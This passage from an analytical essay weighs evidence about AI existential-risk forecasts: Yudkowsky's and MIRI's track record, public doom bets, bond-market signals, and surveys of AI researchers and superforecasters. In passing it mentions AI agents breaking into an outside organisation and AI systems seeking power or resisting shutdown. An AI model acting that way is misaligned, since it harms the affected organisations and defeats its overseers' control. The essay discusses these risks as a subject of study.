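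But Yudkowsky did reverse his view of superintelligence. When he helped to found the institute in 2000, he wanted to bring superintelligence about as soon as possible and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Within a few years he had decided that it would probably be lethal unless its makers first solved a very hard problem, a conclusion that went against the purpose of his own organisation. In 2008 he wrote at length about his earlier mistake.

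His response to deep learning is harder to judge. AI advanced through large companies using enormous amounts of data and computing power, which was not what he had described in 2008. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected that approach to lead. His estimate of the danger did not fall, and by 2022 it was close to certainty. He thinks such systems are harder to make safe because nobody can read a trained network's goals the way a programmer can read code. By the averaging rule, that reason is legitimate only if he would have been less worried if people had kept writing AI by hand. He probably was less worried in the 2000s, when he still hoped that his institute could build a safe AI.

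Garfinkel later listed his own mistakes. He had called his examples cherry-picked without explaining how he chose them, and he said he should have either defended or dropped his broader claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought the conclusion was badly wrong. He argued that anyone who says something new will have a mixed record, and that cautious people have clean records because they made no bold claims. He also noted that many people in AI safety had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He advised correcting for the overconfidence and continuing to listen. Garfinkel replied that being early does not make someone reliable, because people can be early by being more confident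 than the evidence allows.

Ngo and Garfinkel are largely answering different questions. Ngo's view is the better guide to whether Yudkowsky's arguments are worth time, because Yudkowsky raised the problem when hardly anyone else did. Garfinkel's is better for deciding whether to adopt Yudkowsky's probability, since it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and Yudkowsky's old forecasts count against trusting his numbers.

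### Did the old arguments expect AI to misunderstand us?

The other version of the charge is about what MIRI's writers thought the difficulty was. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that grants requests literally. If you ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, it throws her out. Today's language models would not take the request that way, so some critics concluded that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected AI to lack common sense.

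Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejects that version and makes a narrower one. He separates three things that a developer might want:

- an AI that understands human values;
- a usable statement of those values, which people can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is;
- an AI that cares about acting on them.

He agrees that MIRI's writers always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he claims they also thought it would be hard to get a usable statement of those values, and that GPT-4 went a long way towards providing one, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. An AI that understood our values but lied or stayed silent would not provide such a statement.

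Soares's past statements support him. In 2016 he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about, and called it fairly realistic for fictional AI. He then said the critical work lay both in designing a process for learning values and in connecting the AI's decisions to the result.

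Soares replies that, as he has long said, most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and working out which goal to give it is the smaller part. He remembers people saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. MIRI's 2017 research agenda partly supports him, since it warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them. But the same passage said that writing out an operator's intentions in full was implausible, even for simple tasks. MIRI's writers treated both problems as hard in the documents Barnett quotes, so Barnett has the stronger historical argument.

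Progress on one problem should lower a forecaster's estimate of the danger less if they already thought another problem was nearly hopeless. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in 2017 saw a 70% chance that developers would fail to specify good goals and, independently, an 80% chance that they would fail to make an AI adopt them. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 94%. If language models solve the first problem completely, the total falls to 80%. If the person had instead put the chance of the second failure at 99%, the total would fall only from 99.7% to 99%. So Soares's high estimate can stay almost the same despite Barnett's point only if he already thought the second problem was close to hopeless. Otherwise, it should have dropped noticeably.

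Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans at science in general. He called this an update to some of their models. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Barnett suspects this view is why specifying goals looked so hard, because if AI learned language only just before it became dangerous, developers would have no time to use its understanding to make it safe.

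Others accept much of Barnett's history but doubt his conclusions. They argue that a rough grasp of human values may be enough to guide a chatbot but may still go badly wrong when a far more powerful system pushes it to extremes. Barnett answers that this objection raises the standard after the fact. Yudkowsky's essay was about capturing an ordinary person's judgements, and in 2022 Yudkowsky said he was asking only for an AI that would not kill nearly everyone. Barnett's answer deals with the history better than the danger, because even a modest goal could be hard to achieve with a much stronger system.

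A year later Barnett wrote that he still agreed with the post's content but had worded it carelessly. This time he described his target as the belief, common on the forum LessWrong around 2015, that an AI would rigidly follow a slightly flawed goal to a disastrous extreme. By the four steps, he changed his argument but kept his conclusion, which is what he accuses others of doing. The pattern is harmless in his case because critics had mostly attacked claims he did not mean to make.

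Yudkowsky and Soares partly meet this marker. They and their colleagues have admitted that specific developments surprised them, and Yudkowsky made a large reversal early on. But they have not clearly explained how much each surprise should have changed their overall estimate.

### Revisions made for show

A forecaster can easily fake a change of mind to look open-minded. "I've updated on this" is uninformative unless the forecaster gives the old and new estimates. Someone who moves from 90% to 85% after a major surprise may be reporting honestly, but should be able to explain why the surprise justified a change of five points rather than thirty.

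Readers should also check whether the forecaster's conclusion depended on the point conceded. An AI pessimist who admits to having been wrong about which company would lead, or an optimist who admits that chatbots still make things up, has conceded something their conclusion didn't depend on.

The claim that replaces a failed prediction deserves the closest look. Members of the Universal Link admitted that they had misread the prophecy, but they replaced their reading with one that could never be shown to be wrong. A forecaster who says "I expected this test to show the problem, and I now think the problem will appear only in systems too powerful to test" has done the same, unless the new claim comes with some other sign to look for. The new claim may be true, but the forecaster should hold it with less confidence than the old one, because a prediction has failed and nothing checkable has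 replaced it.

People also tend to remember their old views as better than they were. One reviewer of Barnett's post, who had shared the older outlook, wrote that people like himself had plainly changed their minds between 2007 and 2023, and that the first replies to Barnett attacked claims Barnett had not made. Yudkowsky later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that it was a parable about AI, and the reviewer found this denial implausible. He did not suspect dishonesty, having noticed that he could easily list opinions he gave up as a teenager but struggled to name any he gave up in his thirties.

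Forecasters sometimes have good reason not to change their minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried forecasters debate AI risk for weeks, neither side shifted much, but people who have already heard each other's arguments have little reason to. An event that neither side expected is a better time to check whether forecasters change their views.

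## Reading bets and personal sacrifices

People can state or revise a probability without giving anything up, so sceptics ask those who warn of disaster to bet money on it, and look at whether they have quit their jobs or stopped saving. Such behaviour can be evidence that people are likely to be right, but it is much better evidence that they mean what they say.

### Enjoying a doom story

Neil Levy argues in an essay for the Oxford Uehiro Centre that many people enjoy predictions of doom the way they enjoy *Ancient Aliens*, a TV series about alien visitors. Some become so absorbed that they would say they believe the predictions. He cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them.

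Levy contrasts them with climate scientists who predict catastrophe, some of whom are so worried that they decide not to have children. He thinks only a few people become that convinced without good evidence. If he is right, sacrifices like this across a whole field of experts are some evidence that the danger is real. In 2024 he thought it was probably too soon to say whether experts with a high p(doom) belonged in the same category as these scientists.

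The evidence for his historical example is weaker. He says there are only a few, largely anecdotal reports of Millerites abandoning their businesses. But the economists Augenblick and colleagues cite a historian who describes them as sober people, reportedly willing to make very costly financial decisions as the day approached. Nobody can now test how firmly the Millerites believed, but Augenblick and colleagues were able to test Harold Camping's followers.

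### Five dollars now or five hundred later

In May 2011, shortly before the date Camping had predicted for the Rapture, 21 May, the economists set up a table outside a Bible study he led in Alameda, California. For comparison, they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, where few people expected anything to happen that day.

Each participant chose between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, which would be after the Rapture. The procedure was designed to make lying pointless:

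1. Participants looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today.
2. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count. Some participants had a 50% chance of this and others a 6% chance.
3. If it counted, a researcher drew a ball. Participants who had circled that amount received a cheque they could cash in four weeks, and the others received a cheque for $5 that they could cash at once.

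The economists left out four people from Camping's group, two because a mother had discussed the experiment with her daughter and two because they were only observers.

| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 23 | 29 |
| Median sum they would wait for | $500 | $7 |
| Average | $487 | About $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 immediately to any later sum the economists offered, and the economists recorded their answers as $500. The other follower was willing to wait for $200.

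The Adventists' answers provide a baseline for estimating how sure Camping's followers were of the Rapture. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 today, then $500 in four weeks is worth about $357 today to somebody who expects life to go on as usual. A person who prefers the $5 must think the chance of life going on is at most 5 in 357, or 1.4%. Camping's followers were therefore at least 98.6% sure, assuming they were about as impatient as the Adventists. Their answers were private, so they were not trying to impress one another.

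The sample was small, and about half of the people approached dropped out after reading the consent form. Some refused because the experiment looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath. The economists think those people were probably stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to explain the result. Ethics rules kept the economists from testing whether $5,000 or $5 million would have changed anybody's mind.

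Then 21 May passed without the Rapture. Within hours, people on the followers' online forum suggested it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The followers' prediction was wrong even though they had shown as much sincerity as the experiment could measure.

The experiment does not refute Levy, who had allowed that small groups could hold sincere but baseless beliefs. But it shows that the conviction of people who already belong to a movement is weak evidence for its claims. Everyone at the table outside Camping's Bible study had come because of the prophecy or Camping himself. Better evidence would be how many people became convinced after examining the case with no prior attachment to it.

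The test is also limited because someone can sincerely expect a catastrophe within decades and still make ordinary plans for next month. The Adventists, on average, put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetime at about 40%, yet they were willing to wait four weeks for a few extra dollars.

Willingness to make sacrifices is evidence against one kind of false warning, the kind its author doesn't believe. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the person gave up. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he gave up less than a 30-year-old researcher would have. Public sacrifices can also bring attention and admiration, which a private choice between two cheques did not.

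### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they win. To solve this, the optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky or his heirs must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

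Let S be the sum the pessimist receives now, R the repayment, T the number of years, r the yearly interest rate after inflation, and p the probability that the world ends in time. If the pessimist invests S, it grows to S(1 + r)^T. The expected repayment is (1 − p)R, because nobody repays anything if the world ends. The pessimist breaks even when the two are equal:

p = 1 − S(1 + r)^T / R

For Yudkowsky, S is $100, R is $200 and T is 13 years:

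| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At an interest rate of 2% after inflation, Yudkowsky should accept the bet only if he thinks the world has more than a 35% chance of ending by 2030, assuming he cares only about the money. At 5.5%, the $100 would grow to $200 with interest, so he could accept without expecting any catastrophe. Caplan therefore described it as mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%.

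The bet with Caplan does not show that Yudkowsky thought the risk was above 35%. The sum was tiny, and money was not his only motive. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this winning streak to stop the world from being destroyed.

In 2026 Caplan made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns against AI development (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 2030. Repayment is less than four years away, so at 2% interest the bet breaks even if the probability that the world ends by then is about 46%.

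Colbourn had already accepted €10,000 on similar terms in 2024, repayable at the end of 2027, and had the money sent to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He said he did it largely to show how serious he was. He also thought the money would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than in 2027. That is a reason to want it early, however likely the end of the world is. Banks had refused to lend to him because his income was irregular, and the loans he could get cost about 10% a year. Someone whose next best loan costs 10% after inflation breaks even on these terms if the chance of the world ending before repayment is about 30%.

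Caplan asks why people who expect AI to kill everyone don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. The answer depends on how likely they think catastrophe is and how soon. Suppose savings earn 2% after inflation. For someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, a ten-year loan is worthwhile only at a rate below about 3.1%, and ordinary lenders charge more than that. At a 90% chance, the loan is worthwhile at any rate up to about 28%. Caplan's question is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of a catastrophe soon, but not to someone whose estimate is 10%. It is hard to apply to Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain but won't say when.

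### Five metals

The winner of a bet on ordinary events can collect, but a single result may still be poor evidence of who was right. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in the 1970s, to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the combined price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would pay.

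The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five metals fell in price after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's win doesn't prove that he understood the world better, though people still cite it as proof. His win depended partly on the starting date. In 2010, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices were also only loosely connected to the famines Ehrlich was famous for predicting.

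Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon bets on 15 trends, including global temperature. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare. Each side was willing to bet on the trends it expected to go in its favor, and the dispute was over which of them mattered.

### Reading the bond market

Investors who buy government bonds are betting on the future, even if they never mention AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that these bets were evidence against AI transforming the world soon.

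Their argument starts from how people save. You have less reason to save today if you expect to be much richer in ten years, and none if you expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade people to lend. Economists often summarise this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate, σ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it.

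With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which some economists think AI could cause, gives 31%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty. Their model gave a 30-year rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with probabilities based on Cotra's forecasts. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points, yet rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that either powerful AI was further off than many researchers thought or investors were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who believed investors were mistaken could borrow cheaply or bet against government bonds.

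Low interest rates could be evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but hardly about whether it will be safe. The model predicts nearly the same rate whether investors expect catastrophe or prosperity. Raising the chance that transformative AI would be misaligned from 0% to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Paul Christiano has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds, which looks like risking money on powerful AI arriving soon. A bet like this can also pay off for reasons unrelated to AI. Long-term rates rose by two percentage points in 2022, which would have made money for anyone holding such a position. Chow and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

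Some pessimists also have a reason not to make the bet. If AI kills everyone overnight, bond prices won't fall in time for them to collect, and Yudkowsky expects something close to that. He could still gain by borrowing, since he would get the money up front, but only if he has a view about when the end will come.

Other economists doubt that interest rates have to rise. Caleb Maresca of New York University has published models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting transformative AI raises interest rates well before it arrives. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The later model allows for differences between households. If the gains go to shareholders, people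 who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more.

Evidence from bond prices has complicated the argument further. Andrews and Farboodi (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2025, revised July 2026) studied interest rates on US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

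On the simple theory, that would mean good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi put the change in that chance at about 0.1 percentage points a year for each release. But they also list other explanations. Wealthy households may save much of what they gain from AI, which raises demand for safe assets. They also cite work by the economist Howard Kung for the idea that AI may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They say their data cannot settle which explanation is right. Kung and two colleagues question the simple reading in a related paper, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

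The pattern may also depend on who controls the model. According to Andrews and Farboodi, follow-up work found that rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

In 2023, low interest rates looked like fair evidence against very short timelines for transformative AI. They are weaker evidence now, because bond prices have tended to move in the opposite direction to the argument's prediction. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Low rates might mean that investors don't expect transformative AI, but some models also predict low rates if investors do expect it.

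### Bets that settle before the disaster

Both sides of the Olympiad forecasts would be around to see the result, unlike in an end-of-the-world bet. A larger bet of this kind, on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, began in August 2026. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

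MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak, set at least a year earlier. Measuring from the peak means an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. The terms also specify the official data series and how to settle a result close to 15%. Only humans count in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the bet relies on the bettors' reputations.

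At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Their real estimate is probably higher, because they would win only if most people were richer and money mattered less to them. We can infer from the terms only that each side thought its own position was good value.

The result will still be informative. Suppose MacAskill's side put the chance of explosive growth by the end of 2033 at 40% and Moll's side put it at 5% (both figures are invented). Explosive growth would shift the odds eight to one in favour of MacAskill's side (40% divided by 5%). Its absence would shift them only about 1.6 to one in favour of Moll's side (95% divided by 60%), because MacAskill's side also thought that outcome more likely than not.

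Like the Olympiad forecasts, though, the bet doesn't test whether AI is dangerous. Neither does the longer bet described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, because Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI's effect on the world economy is dramatic enough by the end of 2044, whether for better or worse. Caplan himself judges whether the conditions are plausibly met.

A bet about the danger could build on the Hugging Face break-in. One side might bet that a leading company's AI agents will break into an outside organisation again within two years of the company announcing a fix. Both sides would have to agree in advance on a judge and on what counts as a break-in.

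MacAskill's side meets the marker for its claim about growth, because named people have risked substantial sums on clear terms. Yudkowsky partly meets it for his claim about extinction, because he accepted a public bet with a deadline but stood to lose only about $100. Colbourn risked much more but also only partly meets it, because he wanted the publicity as well as the money.

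## Weighing expert endorsement

A bet or a sacrifice can show that someone means what they say, but people who cannot check an argument themselves usually want to know whether qualified people accept it. Three things determine how much an endorsement is worth:

- relevance: whether the person is an expert in the step they are vouching for;
- independence: whether they worked the view out for themselves or took it from someone else;
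- stake: what they gain or lose by saying so.

An endorsement of a warning is evidence for it only if the person would have been less likely to endorse it if the warning were false. Someone who knows nothing about the subject will endorse true and false warnings about equally often, and so will someone whose salary depends on agreeing. Someone who repeats a friend's opinion adds no evidence beyond that opinion.

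### Which experts?

Chemists could judge most of the ozone warning, but nobody is an expert on all six of Carlsmith's premises. Machine learning researchers know how companies train AI, so they can best judge how hard it is to make a system that does not seek power. Security specialists know more about whether such a system could break into other computers and resist a shutdown. Risk analysts can estimate how likely rare failures are in nuclear plants, but they rely on records of how often parts fail, and no such records exist for AI takeovers. Forecasters with good records can turn mixed evidence into a probability, but they have mostly done so on questions resolved within a few years. An AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% is therefore an expert on only some of the premises behind that estimate and an informed amateur on the rest.

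One partial remedy is to ask people only about what they know. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of only the AI risks they had expertise in. Each then chose their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among the concerns but only 20th in severity. The gap may arise because people worry more about vivid dangers outside their field, or because they care about things the severity scale left out. This method improves the estimate for each risk, but it doesn't make anyone an expert on the whole path from today's AI to a catastrophe.

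### Ten engineers and one report

Suppose a warning about a dam has a 5% chance of being true. An engineer who inspects the dam would endorse the warning 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so one endorsement doubles the odds and raises the probability to about 10%. What nine more endorsements add depends on how the other engineers reached their views:

| What the other nine engineers did | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the warning is true |
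|---|---|---|
| Inspected the dam separately | 1,024 | 98% |
| Read the first engineer's report and might have caught a mistake | About 10 | 35% |
| Repeated the first engineer's conclusion | 2 | 10% |

The 35% figure is based on the assumption that each reader is 1.2 times as likely to endorse the report if the warning is true as if it is false. Relying on the same source is therefore less of a problem if readers check it and sometimes reject it.

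A similar rule applies to numerical estimates. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

AI systems provide an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a standard survey question about AI and extinction. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The researchers think the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, the 241 answers add very little to those polls.

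### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, for the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It paid the 2,778 people (15%) who took part. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about future AI advances in general, another about advances within the next 100 years, and the third about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer to each question was 5% or 10%. For the question about AI advances in general, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

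AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

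The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if a few in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

The low response rate would distort the result if worried researchers were more willing to answer. AI Impacts has good evidence that this did not produce the 5% median in 2023. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

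That last result makes the survey better evidence of what AI researchers believe, but weaker evidence about AI. Many respondents had discussed the subject a few times at most, so their answers hardly endorse any particular step of the argument. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The 2024 survey probably also under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts sampled.

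Self-selected respondents can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when people attending a public event at Harvard were asked a version of the general question beforehand, their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but the most obvious difference is that these people had chosen to attend.

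The wording of even a careful survey can cause confusion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that newspapers reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that it does not know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Researchers' forecasts about their own field are also inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098.

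Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and his colleagues found a still larger effect when they changed how they asked about extinction. They first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that the researchers who have thought longest about AI, and so have had the most chance to compare it with other rare events, don't give lower estimates. That is a reasonable defence of its respondents, but people whose answers can change that much had no firm number in mind.

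### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over short periods. It called the project the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, the two groups would share what they knew, compete in teams for cash prizes and converge on good estimates. In most risk categories they did not converge. For AI, the medians were:

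| Chance that AI will cause this by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They knew more about AI, but they were also less independent. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some may have gone because they were already worried, so their attendance doesn't prove that they got their opinions from the movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually concerned.

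The Forecasting Research Institute's later debate between sceptics and worried forecasters involved only 11 people on each side, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried forecasters. The choice of how to combine such figures is largely arbitrary. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%, and a headline could report either as the group's view.

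By 2025 enough time had passed to check the tournament's short-range forecasts. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. Todd found the same pattern in more recent forecasts.

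This supports the experts on the speed of AI progress and should raise the superforecasters' extinction estimate, though not necessarily to the experts' level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superforecaster reached 0.38% by combining a 19% chance of very powerful AI this century with a 2% chance that such AI would kill everyone. Raising the 19% to 60% gives 1.2%, still well under the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which the check did not test.

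### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In a survey in May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated, for each of two scenarios, the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

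| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without assuming either scenario, the experts estimated 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These low figures therefore depend partly on an expectation that AI will develop fairly slowly. In another of the institute's surveys that spring, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. A reader who thinks AI will develop faster than the panel expects should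 give more weight to its estimates for rapid progress.

The panel's 10% doesn't directly confirm the AI Impacts median because the two questions measure different things. A bloodless AI takeover would count only in the AI Impacts survey, while a disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest in charge would count only in the panel's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Perhaps an expert's profession matters little, or perhaps all four groups read the same news about AI.

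### Guesses without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how readers would react if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for the evidence, because a probability alone gives them no reason to believe it. Most forecasts that people trust come from tested methods, but estimates of AI extinction do not. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable.

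Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, who favour forecasting tournaments, pointed out in 2022 that tournaments score people against events, and that for existential risks the scores come too late or never. They proposed also rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That gives people a reason to think carefully, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the forecasters share.

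A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare catastrophes, because the Brier score penalizes errors on small probabilities very lightly. If an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q, the error adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. Reporting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.01% adds about 0.0001, a hundred times less. A forecaster could overstate or understate every rare danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

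Even Geoffrey Hinton accepts much of this. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him calling 10% "not unreasonable" but adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

AI Impacts has two replies. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses refute that. Second, governments have to base their decisions on guesses about the future anyway, and the stated guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guesses of a few. Both replies are sound, but they justify investigating the danger rather than trusting the figure.

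A more ambitious reply is to forecast smaller disasters, which people can count. Harford describes a new project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. The institute's human experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, so the next few years will provide some evidence about whether the experts are too alarmed or too calm. They will provide less evidence about how often a small disaster grows into a huge one, which is the step in Carlsmith's argument that depends most on judgement.

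AI forecasters have the same problem with untested questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

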